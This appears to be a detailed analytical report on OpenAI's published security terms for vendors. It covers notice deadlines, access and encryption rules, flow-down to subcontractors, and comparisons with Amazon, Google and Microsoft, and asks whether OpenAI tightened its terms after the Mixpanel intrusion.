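OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) date from 23 June 2025, more than four months before the Mixpanel intrusion, so they are the baseline for judging anything OpenAI has added since. They cover firms that provide goods, services or software to OpenAI. Publishing the measures online doesn't by itself bind a vendor, but a contract can incorporate them. The data processing terms that OpenAI (2023) wrote for its vendors incorporate the measures as a minimum. It is unclear whether Mixpanel had agreed to either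 document.

In the measures, "OpenAI Data" means any information that a vendor receives or collects from OpenAI, or on OpenAI's behalf, as part of its work. This includes labelling instructions and access keys as well as users' personal data, and probably model weights on a rented machine.

#### Notice of incidents

OpenAI requires a vendor to notify it in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of an actual or suspected incident. Because the clause covers suspected incidents, the vendor can't wait until its investigation ends while a thief keeps using stolen keys. But a warning that meets the 48-hour deadline can still come too late. At Fireworks, for example, the intruder reached Uber's data the day after Fireworks noticed the misuse.

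The deadline applies only to incidents that involve OpenAI's data. If a model escapes from a tester's sandbox and attacks a third party's systems, that might not count, because nobody has taken or altered OpenAI's data. Another clause requires vendors to report threats to their service "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of hours.

The 48-hour deadline also applies only to the first alert. The 2023 terms entitle OpenAI to the identities of everyone whose data a breach may have affected, but set no deadline for providing them, so the terms might not have prevented a delay like the one before Mixpanel handed over its dataset.

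#### Access and encryption

When a worker leaves or changes jobs, the vendor must cancel their credentials within one business day. This guards against resentful former employees and thieves who find a forgotten account. However, someone who leaves on a Friday evening could still log in on Sunday without putting the vendor in breach.

The vendor must also check, at least once a quarter, who can access the systems that store OpenAI's data and whether they still need that access. This review can catch unneeded permissions held by people who haven't left, such as temporary access for a project that ended months ago.

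Vendors must route staff logins through a single login service that requires a second factor, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. Codes sent by text message would satisfy this clause, but attackers can phish them. If that happened at Mixpanel, the company could have met the requirement and still let the attacker in.

The encryption clause is among the most precise. The vendor must encrypt data crossing a network with TLS 1.2, the protocol that protects most web traffic, or something equally strong, and must switch off older versions. It must encrypt stored data with a strong cipher such as AES-256 and change its encryption keys at least once a year. These rules protect against someone who taps a connection or steals a disk, but do little against an intruder who logs in with a valid account, because the system decrypts the data for any logged-in user.

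#### Audits, tests and repairs

The vendor must hire an independent auditor each year to review its controls against a recognised standard. OpenAI's examples are SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The audit is meant to find controls that the vendor has documented but not put into practice.

A vendor that provides online services must also arrange a yearly penetration test, in which outsiders try to break into the service, everything the vendor exposes to the internet, and its internal network. The test can reveal security holes that nobody at the vendor had noticed.

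The vendor then has 60 days from discovery to fix critical and high-severity flaws that affect OpenAI's data, or it can promptly tell OpenAI what else it has done to reduce the risk and how much risk remains. The clause doesn't require the vendor to get OpenAI's approval for the substitute, so a vendor could miss the 60 days without breaching the contract, as long as it sent that notice promptly. The clause also includes no scale for deciding which flaws are "high".

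#### The vendor's own suppliers

OpenAI's flow-down clause requires a vendor to sign written terms "at least as stringent" as OpenAI's with its own suppliers. It covers subprocessors, subcontractors and critical suppliers that can access OpenAI's data or that support the vendor's service. The vendor must assess each one before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. The clause guards against a vendor that meets its own duties but hands the data to a careless subcontractor. It is stricter than OpenAI's promise to its own customers, which requires only "comparable" duties.

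Flow-down gets weaker with each step along the chain. OpenAI has no contract with the vendor's supplier, so if that supplier skips its access reviews, OpenAI normally has to rely on the vendor to notice and complain. A small vendor can't dictate terms to its cloud provider, so it will probably accept the provider's standard contract, even if that contract is less strict than OpenAI's.

Flow-down requirements cannot bind the makers of free software such as LiteLLM, so a vendor needs duties it can carry out alone. For example, OpenAI requires vendors that write software to scan the outside code they use for known flaws before release. Such a scan would probably have missed the tampered LiteLLM releases on the morning they appeared, because nobody had reported them yet.

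The 2023 terms also let OpenAI act directly when a vendor brings in a new subprocessor. The vendor must give OpenAI 30 days' notice before the subprocessor handles OpenAI's data, and OpenAI may object for any reason. If they can't find a workable solution, OpenAI may end the contract and recover unused prepaid fees. The vendor remains fully liable for what its subprocessors do with the data.

#### Inspection and repayment

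Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, OpenAI or its auditor may inspect a vendor's relevant books, records and facilities, after reasonable notice, until one year after the contract ends. OpenAI doesn't need to suspect a breach. The 2023 terms allow an audit only if the law or a regulator requires one, or if OpenAI reasonably believes the vendor has breached the contract.

The extra year is useful because a former vendor may still hold data, but it may be too short. If the dates in the Pornhub case are correct, an inspection right like OpenAI's would have expired while Pornhub's old data was still available.

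If a vendor's breach of the required security measures causes an incident, the vendor must repay certain costs that OpenAI has paid, such as legally required notices, a call centre and credit monitoring. The liability limits in the main contract cap the amount. The repayment clause doesn't cover the value of a stolen trade secret, which could be far larger than the cost of a call centre. OpenAI would also have to show that the vendor broke a particular measure, so vague wording in the measures weakens the clause.

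The measures are weakest on the fourth condition because the vendor owes repayment only if there is an incident. A vendor that skips its penetration test but has no breach owes nothing under this clause. The measures also include no right to suspend the vendor or end the contract, although the main contract may well include both.

### Words that weaken a duty

Four parts of OpenAI's measures, including those on access control and fixing flaws, begin by requiring "industry standard" practices or programmes. The phrase doesn't identify a standard. After an incident, the vendor can point to competitors that did the same, and the developer has to find an expert to testify that better firms did more. If most firms in a market store permanent keys, a vendor that also does so may well meet the industry standard.

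A requirement to use "commercially reasonable efforts" lets a vendor weigh the duty against its cost. OpenAI holds vendors to this standard when they answer its security questionnaires, so a busy vendor has some excuse for leaving one unfinished. Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) defines "reasonable" partly by the size and complexity of the vendor's business, so a small firm could owe less protection than a large one for the same data.

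A duty to provide documents "upon request" depends on the developer's diligence in asking. OpenAI's vendors, for example, have to send their audit reports, activity logs and lists of critical suppliers only if OpenAI asks for them. If OpenAI doesn't ask for three years, a vendor that sends no reports in that time hasn't broken the contract. A fixed date works better, because if a report is due every 31 January and hasn't arrived by 1 February, the developer can see that the vendor is in breach.

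A vague term like "industry standard" can be useful because its meaning changes with the industry, whereas a contract that names a particular encryption protocol may still name it after researchers have broken it. A general duty can also cover failures that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. OpenAI's encryption clause combines a general duty to use strong methods with a named minimum, so a vendor that uses anything weaker than the minimum is clearly in breach. Most of the vaguer clauses would benefit from a named minimum too.

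For example, OpenAI requires vendors to monitor network traffic and logs continuously and "act promptly on any alerts". A vendor could comply with a badly configured system that hardly ever raises an alert. At Mixpanel the attacker exported a dataset, so a testable clause for an analytics firm might read:

> The vendor's system will alert an on-call engineer within 15 minutes if any account exports more than 10,000 of the developer's records in an hour. The engineer will suspend the account within one hour unless the vendor has confirmed that the export is legitimate. The developer may run an unannounced test export of dummy records once a quarter. If the test raises no alert, the developer may stop sending data until a repeat test succeeds.

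The vendor can fail to meet this clause, the developer can detect the failure by running the test, and failure has consequences even if no one attempts a theft. The numbers are illustrative, since the right threshold depends on how much the vendor's staff normally export. A thief who knew the threshold could stay under it by taking 9,000 records an hour, which is a good reason to keep the general duty as well.

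### How other companies' terms compare

Amazon (2024), Google and Microsoft (2026) also publish security terms for their suppliers in general, not only for those that work on AI.

| Subject | OpenAI | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | 48 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | The deadline in the contract or privacy law, or "without undue delay", whichever is sooner |
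| Closing a former worker's access | One business day | 24 hours | "Promptly" | 48 hours |
| Reviewing who has access | Every quarter | Every 90 days | "Regular" reviews | Reviews at no fixed interval |
| Fixing flaws | 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws, or a report on other safeguards | No fixed number of days | One month for most patches, 90 days for other material flaws | Monthly scans, with priorities based on risk |
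| Use of subcontractors | Terms at least as stringent | Amazon's written consent, and the same terms | Google's written consent, and the same duties | Advance notice, and terms at least as protective |

No company is strictest on every requirement. Amazon has the shortest notice period, but it sets no deadline in days for repairs. Some of the time limits are also hard to compare because they are counted in business days. Over a weekend, for example, Microsoft's 48 hours can run out before OpenAI's one business day does.

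Amazon also requires suppliers to report when someone keeps access for more than 24 hours after they should have lost it. The supplier must do this within 24 hours of finding out, so a supplier that discovers a forgotten account and hides it commits a second breach.

Another Amazon clause bars suppliers from accessing Amazon's information in bulk, for example through a database query or a mass transfer, without its authorisation. Even with authorisation, only named staff who need the access may have it, and the supplier must log each use. The yearly penetration test Amazon requires must also include simulated phishing, which OpenAI's clause doesn't mention. These rules might not have stopped the Mixpanel attacker, but they address the attacker's method more directly than a general duty to monitor does.

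When documents conflict, Amazon also requires the supplier to follow whichever term better protects Amazon's information. OpenAI could benefit from the same rule. Its 2025 measures require a vendor's suppliers to accept terms "at least as stringent", while its 2023 data terms require "substantially the same" obligations and take priority over the main agreement if the two conflict. A vendor might argue that the looser wording governs personal data, although it could comply with both by following the stricter one.

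Google's requirements carry stronger consequences. Google may suspend a vendor's access to its information immediately if it reasonably determines that the vendor isn't complying, and it may end the contract if the vendor doesn't fix a serious failure within a reasonable time. Neither step requires a data breach. Google may also run its own penetration tests on vendors' systems, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary from a tester the vendor chose.

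Microsoft pairs each requirement with the evidence a supplier must be able to produce. For example, suppliers may not leave passwords or access keys in their software's source files. The evidence includes a current tool for finding exposed keys and a record that the supplier cancelled any key it found. Checking for that record would reveal a lapse like LiteLLM's failure to cancel its exposed master key.

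Microsoft's rule on checking identities is much more specific than OpenAI's. OpenAI requires vendors to verify the identity of their workers. Microsoft requires the supplier to confirm, by voice and appearance, that the person who starts work is the person it interviewed. The worker's home address must also match their bank details and the address where the supplier ships their equipment. An impostor could still get through, but an assessor would have records to check. The security requirements Microsoft published in October 2024 did not include this rule (Microsoft, 2024).

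Anthropic and Meta don't appear to have published security terms for their suppliers. They may still have such terms, since companies often keep them in private contracts, and Anthropic's promises to its own customers imply that it has some. Meta's *Data Security Requirements* apply to developers whose apps use data from Meta's platform, not to Meta's suppliers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company's vendor terms are stricter or looser than OpenAI's.

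### One set of terms for every vendor

The same terms can be too demanding for a small vendor and too weak for one that holds model weights. OpenAI's physical security clause requires round-the-clock video surveillance, and controls at every location where someone may store or open its data. Read literally, the clause requires a freelance translator who opens an OpenAI document at home to keep cameras running all night and log visitors. The terms also require the translator to hire an independent auditor every year, which could easily cost more than the work pays.

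A small firm that receives such terms can turn down the work, negotiate, or sign and hope that nobody checks. The last choice is the worst for the developer, because the contract then doesn't describe what the vendor does. If the developer knows this and carries on, it may also find the terms harder to enforce later.

The same numbers are generous for a company that holds model weights, because an intruder can copy a model long before a 60-day repair deadline expires. OpenAI can add stricter terms to individual contracts, so the published measures may be only a minimum. The measures vary a little by type of vendor, since only firms with online services need penetration tests, but they include no specific requirements for weights or for access to unreleased models.

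Companies usually sort vendors into tiers by how much harm a failure could do, and give each tier different duties. Microsoft publishes a detailed example. A supplier that holds only ordinary confidential data and uses no subcontractors can assess its own compliance. A supplier that keeps highly confidential data, such as information about products in development, on its own systems needs an independent assessment or an ISO 27001 certificate. Suppliers of AI systems need separate assurance for those systems.

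In Microsoft's independent assessment, an outsider checks the supplier's own answers against evidence. The *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists 63 requirements and gives the assessor no option to mark one as failed. The supplier has to correct any failure before submitting the report. This gives the supplier a strong reason to fix problems, but Microsoft may learn little about how many there were.

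Google's tiers depend partly on where people work. Stricter terms apply if a vendor's staff can reach protected information through Google's systems or devices and at least 15 of them work for Google from the vendor's premises. They must then work in a closed room without phones or bags, and the vendor must keep guards on site at all hours. If the vendor has more than one security incident within 90 days, Google can make it pay for an outside assessment. Google also varies its security questionnaires with the type of project and the sensitivity of the data, and it has separate guidelines for low-risk work.

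An AI developer could use tiers like these, with each one adding to the duties above it:

| What the vendor can reach | Example | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive | Caterer | Report a hacked email account, because thieves could use it to send false invoices |
| Limited personal data | Analytics firm | 48-hour notice, a second login factor and a fixed date for deleting data |
| Secret instructions, keys or unreleased models | Labelling or testing firm | 24-hour notice, physical security keys, short-lived credentials and unannounced tests |
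| Model weights | Cloud provider | Notice within hours, the developer's approval for every copy, and repair of critical flaws within days |

Assigning vendors to the right tier is difficult. The danger comes from what a vendor can access, and what it sells is a poor guide to that. Fireworks' key to Cursor's training records is read-only, which would suggest a middle tier, but the records contain credentials, so the risk is higher. A developer should therefore inspect a sample of the data it sends a vendor before choosing a tier, and again whenever the work changes.

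Microsoft lets most suppliers choose their own profile. A supplier that claims to do low-risk work can avoid an independent assessment, but Microsoft's staff can then give it only work that matches the profile. Microsoft also accepts self-assessment for highly confidential data if all the work takes place on Microsoft's or a customer's network. That makes sense for stored data, because the supplier doesn't run the systems. But the supplier's staff still have working accounts, and one contractor's access was reportedly enough to let outsiders use Mythos.

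Tiering also applies the strictest terms to cloud providers, the vendors best able to refuse them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are used to setting terms for their own suppliers, and it is unclear whether any of them accepted OpenAI's published measures or negotiated different ones. The measures are therefore a better guide to what OpenAI asks of a small analytics firm than to how its cloud providers protect its weights. A developer whose provider rejects its top-tier terms can still choose which models to run on that provider's machines.

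## What "stricter" has meant since the incidents

In November 2025, after the Mixpanel incident, OpenAI announced that it was raising its security requirements for all partners and vendors. Whether it has done so depends partly on what counts as stricter. A developer can make its vendor terms stricter by tightening numerical requirements, widening the terms' scope, checking compliance more or imposing firmer consequences for violations.

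Suppose a labelling firm has 48 hours to report a theft of a developer's data. The developer could make this rule stricter by cutting the deadline to 24 hours. It could also widen the rule's scope, either by applying the deadline to consultants too or by making the firm report break-ins in which nobody took any data. It could check compliance more closely by starting to read the firm's incident log every quarter, and it could make the consequences firmer so that the firm loses money or work if it reports late.

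A developer can make one of these changes without the others. A 24-hour deadline that nobody checks may protect the developer less than a 48-hour deadline with a penalty. Outsiders can see a new number in a published document, but most checking happens in private, so a comparison of public terms tends to overstate the importance of numbers.

### The general terms after the promise

Higher requirements would most obviously appear in OpenAI's Supplier Security Measures, the general terms for its vendors. In June 2026, seven months after the promise, the published version was still dated 23 June 2025. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer version since, and in October 2026 it was still referring vendors to the measures by name.

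The notice period for incidents is 48 hours in OpenAI's data processing terms of October 2023, the 2025 measures and the Supplier Code of October 2026. In 2023 OpenAI required notice "immediately", with 48 hours as the outer limit. The later texts require it "without undue delay", which is slightly softer, but they also cover suspected incidents, so a vendor has to report earlier in its investigation. OpenAI had already made that change by June 2025, before the intrusion at Mixpanel.

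OpenAI could have raised its requirements without changing the public page by writing stricter terms into individual contracts, and it may well have done so for the vendors that worry it most. But the promise covered "all partners and vendors", and the simplest way to keep it would have been to change the standard document. The 2023 terms set the minimum by referring to the web page where OpenAI publishes the measures. OpenAI could therefore have argued that a new version of the page raised the minimum for every vendor that had signed those terms, though a vendor could have disputed whether a later edit bound it.

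OpenAI's announcement also promised "additional and expanded security reviews" of its vendors. These are harder to trace because OpenAI hasn't published how many vendors it has reviewed, what it asked them, or whether any failed.

Job adverts offer some indirect evidence, though they don't show that anyone has reviewed a vendor. OpenAI's *Third Party Risk Manager, APAC* describes a programme, still being built, to assess, onboard and monitor vendors, with a strong focus on electronics manufacturing in Asia. OpenAI's *Vendor Security Program Manager* is closer to what OpenAI promised. That manager would build the vendor security programme and assess risks at suppliers including software firms, cloud providers and chip suppliers. But OpenAI may have planned this work before the intrusion at Mixpanel, in which case any growth in its reviews since then may be due as much to that plan as to the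 incident.

### What the Supplier Code adds

The Supplier Code of Conduct, which OpenAI updated on 15 October 2026, is the document that most plausibly covers "all partners and vendors". It applies to suppliers, partners and staffing agencies, and to their subcontractors. Most of it concerns other subjects, such as forced labour, bribery and pollution, but one section covers privacy and data security.

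The Code's 48-hour deadline includes the words "or sooner if required by their agreement", which suggests that OpenAI treats 48 hours as a minimum standard and gives some vendors less time. Another passage mentions "heightened supply chain security restrictions" in some vendors' contracts, including measures that OpenAI needs in order to serve public-sector customers. So stricter private terms probably exist, though the Code doesn't reveal what they contain or when OpenAI introduced them.

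The Code's list of incidents is wider than the definition in the 2025 measures, which covers only harm to OpenAI's data inside the systems of a vendor or its subprocessors. The list includes:

- **Compromised models or systems.** The Code doesn't define a compromised model. The phrase would naturally cover stolen weights or a model that someone has tampered with. It might also cover a case like Mythos, in which outsiders used a restricted model through a contractor's access, but a vendor could argue that nobody had compromised the model itself.
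- **Material vulnerabilities.** Under the 2025 measures a vendor has to report a vulnerability "promptly". Under the Code, it has 48 hours to report a serious one, even if no attacker has used it.
- **Unauthorised subprocessors.** If a labelling firm discovers that one of its contractors has passed OpenAI's files to another company, it has to report this even if the files are safe.

The list may be weaker than it looks because the Code has no rule for which text prevails if it conflicts with the 2025 measures or the vendor's contract. Under the Code, incident reporting should "align with" both, and the Code supplements the contract without replacing it. A vendor that did not report a serious but unexploited flaw for a week could cite the narrower definition in the measures. OpenAI could reply that a supplement is supposed to add duties.

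The clause on AI tools is probably the largest substantive change from the 2023 terms. Under the Code, vendors must disclose any AI tool, model provider or subprocessor that handles OpenAI's data or work products, and they can't use it unless OpenAI approves. The 2023 terms gave vendors general permission to use subprocessors, as long as they gave OpenAI 30 days' notice and it didn't object.

Suppose a consultant at one of OpenAI's vendors wants to use an AI service to transcribe meetings about an unreleased product. Under the 2023 terms, the vendor would notify OpenAI of the new subprocessor and could start using it a month later. Under the Code, the vendor would have to wait for OpenAI's answer, however long that took. The Code also bars using OpenAI's data to train models. A model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data, and one company's documents are hard to remove from it after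 training.

The rule addresses unreviewed tools like the one that let an attacker into Vercel. But the vendor also has to block unapproved tools or look for them, because a written rule doesn't stop an employee from clicking "allow". Since "AI tools" could include spam filters, search engines and the writing aids built into office software, a vendor that took the clause literally might send OpenAI a very long list. OpenAI would have to read that list carefully for its approvals to mean much.

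Another clause, which could matter for vendors that test models, bars them from concealing material information about "safety-relevant defects" in the evaluations and technical services they supply to OpenAI. A testing firm that found a fault in its sandbox and concealed it would break the Code, even if no model had escaped. The clause sets no deadline for disclosure.

Vendors must take part in assessments and audits that OpenAI starts, and must identify relevant subcontractors on reasonable request. The Code is vaguer about what happens when a vendor falls short. The two sides agree on a timetable for fixes, and OpenAI "may take appropriate action" over material or persistent failures, consistent with its agreements. The Code therefore gives OpenAI little power beyond what its contract with the vendor already provides.

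It is hard to tell which of these duties are new. The 2025 measures already referred to a Supplier Code, so an earlier version existed by then, but no full copy appears to be public. The only trace is a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, online by April 2026, in which one user asked for the document and another described its scope as suppliers and their subsidiaries, affiliates, subcontractors and "sub tier suppliers". That description leaves out partners and staffing agencies. OpenAI may have added those two groups later, which would fit its promise to "all partners and vendors", or the forum user may have shortened the Code's wording. The thread contains nothing about the old Code's security rules, so the clause on AI tools could date from October 2026 or from well before the incident.

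### The June 2026 measures for professional services

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, dated 26 June 2026, are a clearer case of tightening. They apply to firms that provide services such as consulting, implementation or support, either to OpenAI or to its customers on its behalf. A typical example would be a consultancy that connects OpenAI's models to a bank's records.

| Subject | General measures, June 2025 | Professional services measures, June 2026 |
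|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Fixing flaws | 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws, or a report on other safeguards | 15 days for critical, 30 for high and 90 for moderate flaws, unless OpenAI approves another period |
| Encryption across a network | TLS 1.2 or higher | TLS 1.3 or higher |
| Checking workers' identity | Required, with no named standard | The highest level in the US government's guidelines, or an equivalent that OpenAI approves |
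| Record of workers | A current list of everyone with access | A staffing plan 15 days before work starts, updated within 24 hours of any change |
| Work for other AI labs | No rule | No similar work at the same time without OpenAI's approval |
| Subcontractors | An assessment, and terms at least as stringent | OpenAI's prior written approval, an assessment, and terms at least as protective |
| Single sign-on | All staff logins | "Where feasible" |
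| Independent audit | Every year | "Periodic" |
| Penetration test | Every year, for online services only | For every vendor covered, at no stated interval |
| Validated encryption software | Required for stored data | Not mentioned |
| Data after the contract ends | Delete or return it, as OpenAI chooses | Keep it for seven years by default, except customers' data |
| Repaying OpenAI's costs | If the vendor's breach of the measures caused the incident | No breach of the measures needed |

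#### Deadlines and encryption

A vendor that finds a critical flaw on 1 March has until 30 April to fix it under OpenAI's general measures, but only until 16 March under the newer ones. The change in who decides on exceptions may matter more. Under the general measures, a vendor can substitute other safeguards without OpenAI's approval, while under the newer ones it can take longer to fix the flaw only if OpenAI agrees in writing.

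The newer deadlines also cover every flaw in the systems the vendor uses for the work, including those its own scans reveal. The older 60-day limit is in the clause on penetration tests, which applies only to vendors with online services. The older clause counts from the day of discovery, but the newer one doesn't specify when its 15 days begin and still has no severity scale.

The 24-hour notice period also covers more events. It applies if an intruder gets into OpenAI's systems, a customer's systems or any system the vendor uses for the work. The 2025 definition might not cover an intruder who took over a consultant's account and used it to enter a bank's network, because the break-in happened on the bank's machines.

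The move to TLS 1.3 removes older encryption options that administrators could misconfigure. It also gives every connection fresh keys, so someone who records traffic today can't decrypt it later by stealing the server's long-term key. Both changes help, but none of the vendor incidents since November 2025 is known to have involved intercepted traffic. The attackers mostly logged in with stolen credentials or slipped malicious code into software.

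The newer text changes less on stolen credentials. Like the older one, it requires a second login factor but accepts codes that a fake login page can capture. It also has no rule on bulk exports, the method the Mixpanel attacker used.

#### Who does the work

Many of the new duties concern individuals. The staffing plan must name everyone who will provide the service or have access to confidential data, OpenAI's systems, or its customers' systems. Only people on the approved plan may have access. OpenAI sets how often the vendor must confirm that the plan is accurate.

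OpenAI can compare the plan with its own login records and close the account of anyone who isn't on it, without waiting for the vendor to notice. When a worker leaves, the vendor still has one business day to close accounts on its own systems, but it must report the departure within two hours if OpenAI or the customer manages the account. If the vendor reports on time, this removes much of the weekend gap for the accounts OpenAI controls.

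The vendor must check each worker's identity to Identity Assurance Level 3, the highest of three levels in guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. At that level, a trained agent supervises the check and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. This makes it much harder for an impostor to get the job with borrowed documents, but it doesn't stop a genuine employee from sharing access with friends, as a contractor reportedly did with Mythos.

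OpenAI also requires a criminal records search going back seven years, where the law permits one. It treats the search as a separate control, which is sensible because a clean record is useful only if it belongs to the person being screened.

The people on the staffing plan may not "simultaneously support another AI lab with similar Services" without OpenAI's written approval. A consultant who tuned models for OpenAI and a rival at the same time could pass on what worked without copying any files. The rule reduces that risk, but it applies only to individuals, so the same consultancy can serve both labs with separate teams. It also ends with the assignment, so a consultant could move straight from OpenAI's project to a rival's.

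A labelling firm would find this rule hard to apply, because many graders work part-time through several platforms and the firm may not know who else pays them. The rule also wouldn't have kept developers' material apart at Mercor, where the danger came from several customers sharing one vendor, regardless of who did the grading. Storing each customer's files separately, with different keys, would do more to reduce that danger. Both sets of measures require vendors to separate OpenAI's data from other customers' data "logically", which generally means using software controls and doesn't require separate machines.

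#### Data and devices

Unlike OpenAI's announcement after Mixpanel, the June measures limit how much customer data reaches vendors. A consultant may not move customer data out of the customer's own systems without the customer's written approval. Before keeping any of it on its own machines, a vendor must write a plan stating where the data will go, who will handle it and when the vendor will delete it. OpenAI must receive the plan at least 15 days before any data moves.

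This form of data minimisation is the most promising part of the document, but it protects only what customers own or generate. The names and email addresses at Mixpanel were OpenAI's records of its own users, so the clause might not cover similar records.

The newer measures also forbid staff to use personal email, storage or messaging tools for confidential data. Staff may work only on devices the vendor manages, unless OpenAI approves another device. The vendor must be able to wipe each machine remotely.

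#### Checks and consequences

If a vendor notices that it isn't meeting the measures, it must tell OpenAI "without delay", even if there has been no incident, and write a plan to fix the problem, which OpenAI has to approve. This partly closes a gap in the general measures, which let a vendor keep quiet if it skips a control but suffers no breach. The 2023 terms similarly required a vendor that discovered it had broken them to audit itself and send OpenAI a report. Under those terms, however, the two sides agreed on the time for repairs, whereas OpenAI can now reject the whole plan.

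The duty still depends on the vendor looking for gaps and being honest about them. OpenAI's right to inspect is roughly what it was in 2025.

OpenAI is now more likely to be repaid after an incident, because it no longer has to show that the vendor broke the security measures, which could take months. A vendor that did everything right could still have to pay the reasonable costs of an incident, up to the liability limit in its contract. This gives vendors a reason to go beyond the listed controls, though some will just buy insurance or raise their prices.

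One restriction may work against customers. OpenAI bars vendors from telling a customer about an incident involving that customer's systems unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. Read literally, the clause means that a consultant who spots an intruder in a hospital's network has to report it to OpenAI within 24 hours but can't warn the hospital without permission. OpenAI reasonably wants one accurate message instead of several conflicting ones, but the clause would be safer with an exception for attacks in progress.

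#### Where the newer text is looser

OpenAI's general measures require single sign-on, meaning one login service for all systems, for every staff login. The newer measures require it only "where feasible", perhaps because consultants often have to use logins that the customer issues. But the clause doesn't specify who decides what is feasible, so a vendor with an old system that is hard to adapt can decide for itself.

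The audit clause no longer sets a yearly interval, so a vendor could commission a SOC 2 report every three years and call that periodic. The penetration test clause now covers every vendor under these measures, not only those with online services, but it sets no interval either. In both cases, the scope or the repair deadline became stricter while the requirement on how often to check became weaker. A 15-day limit on fixing what a test finds does much less to improve security if tests are rare.

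In 2025, OpenAI required vendors to encrypt stored data with software that meets a recognised validation standard, such as the American FIPS 140. The newer text specifies a strong cipher but no longer requires validation. A strong cipher can still fail if a programmer implements it badly, and independent testing is meant to catch such mistakes. The general measures require video surveillance around the clock at every site, but the newer text requires it only "where appropriate", which is probably an improvement for firms whose staff work from ordinary offices.

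The oddest change is that vendors must keep confidential data for seven years unless the contract or the data plan sets a different period. Customers' data is an exception, and vendors should delete it once they no longer need it for the work. OpenAI may have been thinking of invoices and staffing records, which companies often keep for that long, but its definition of confidential data is broad enough to include technical instructions and personal data.

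The rule can also require a vendor to keep a file for years after OpenAI's right to inspect ends. Suppose a consultancy receives a file from OpenAI on 1 June 2027 and the contract ends on 30 June. OpenAI's right to inspect ends a year later, on 30 June 2028. If the seven years start when the file arrives, the consultancy has to keep it until June 2034, nearly six years after OpenAI could last check how it was stored.

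### Why this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison

The two columns of the table cover different kinds of vendor, so they don't show how OpenAI's terms changed after the Mixpanel incident, even though their dates fall on either side of it. Mixpanel sold OpenAI software, so the general measures would most naturally apply to a firm like it. An analytics company that signed up with OpenAI in July 2026 might have received the same 48-hour and 60-day terms as one that signed up a year earlier.

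OpenAI had another reason to write the newer measures. On 14 June 2026, twelve days before the date on those measures, it launched its Partner Network, through which firms such as Accenture and BCG help customers adopt its models (OpenAI, 2026). It put $150 million into the programme and aimed to train 300,000 certified consultants by year's end. It also began a pilot in which partners' specialists work more closely with its own engineers on complicated projects.

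Consultants who work inside customers' systems create risks that an analytics firm doesn't, and large customers would probably have demanded terms like these even if nobody had attacked Mixpanel. Much of the June text fits that explanation, including the duty to follow customers' own policies and the rule that keeps data on customers' machines. The launch announcement doesn't mention the measures, so the link is an inference from the dates and the content. The measures don't mention Mixpanel either, whereas Anthropic tied its new rules for test vendors directly to the failures at Irregular.

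It is also unclear how many consultants the measures cover. They apply when a firm works for OpenAI or on its behalf. A partner that signs its own contract with a customer and merely uses OpenAI's models may not count, so its staff might need none of these checks.

The document's date may not be when its requirements began. OpenAI marks the document "Updated", as it does its other policies, so an earlier version may have included some of the same duties. Even a term first published in June 2026 could have been in private contracts for years.

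Public documents indicate that by mid-2026 OpenAI was asking considerably more of its professional services firms than its general measures require of other vendors, mostly through shorter deadlines, closer control over individual workers and more decisions that need its approval. It had also loosened a few duties. For vendors like Mixpanel, there is no public evidence that any numerical requirement in the general measures has tightened, and it is unclear whether the Code's wider list of incidents is new.

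That doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, which was vague and could have been kept entirely through private contracts and reviews. But seven months later, outsiders couldn't confirm from the standard terms that OpenAI had kept it. A copy of the Supplier Code from before November 2025 would show which of its duties are new. Finding out whether ordinary vendors face tougher terms would require seeing a contract that OpenAI signed with an analytics or support firm in 2026.

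## How a developer can check that a vendor complies

To check that a vendor meets a requirement, a developer needs evidence, which is called assurance. Even a strict contract only records what the vendor agreed to do. If the contract requires the vendor to encrypt its laptops, a device-management report that lists any unencrypted ones is assurance. A developer could also get this report from a vendor whose contract doesn't require encryption.

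### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Costs vary a lot with the size of the vendor.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it covers | How soon it goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor | Anything the developer asks about | As soon as the vendor changes a practice | Hours of staff time on each side |
| Certificate or audit report | An auditor whom the vendor hires | The systems and controls the vendor puts in scope | Gradually, though buyers often expect a new report each year | Often thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, which the vendor pays |
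| Outside scan or security rating | A rating firm, or the developer | Only what is visible from the internet | Within days or weeks, unless someone repeats the scan | A subscription, usually cheap per vendor |
| Penetration-test summary | Testers, whom the vendor usually hires | The systems the testers had permission to attack | When the vendor next changes those systems | Days or weeks of specialists' time |
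| Inspection of settings and logs | The developer's staff, or an assessor they choose | The systems they open, and past events in the logs | Settings can change the next day | Days of skilled work on both sides |
| Continuous monitoring | Software connected to the vendor's systems | The settings and events the software can read | Within minutes or hours if the connection fails | Setting it up, then staff to deal with alerts |

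The order reflects how hard it is for a vendor to give a false picture of its security. It is a poor guide to how much each method covers, since a questionnaire can cover staff training or old paper files, which no scan can detect.

A security rating firm scans the internet addresses that seem to belong to a company, looks for signs of weak security such as outdated software, and turns the results into a score. The firm doesn't need the vendor's cooperation, so the vendor has no chance to give flattering answers. But the scan covers only what is visible from outside the company, so a good rating for Mixpanel would have given OpenAI very little information about whether a Mixpanel employee would fall for a fraudulent text message.

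Vendors often share only a summary of a penetration test, because the full report could help an attacker. A useful summary gives the dates, the systems the testers attacked, the number of serious flaws they found, and whether they retested the fixes. Without a list of systems, a developer can't tell whether the testers attacked the one that holds its data.

A developer can answer more specific questions by inspecting the vendor, if the contract gives it the right to do so. At LiteLLM, anyone who checked the list of active keys after the leak in May 2026 could have seen that the exposed master key still worked. Monitoring software could have repeated that check every day, but only if someone had connected it to the right system and specified what it should check.

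The developer can also produce some strong evidence itself, for example by testing from inside a vendor's sandbox whether the internet is reachable.

### How an auditor produces a SOC 2 Type 2 report

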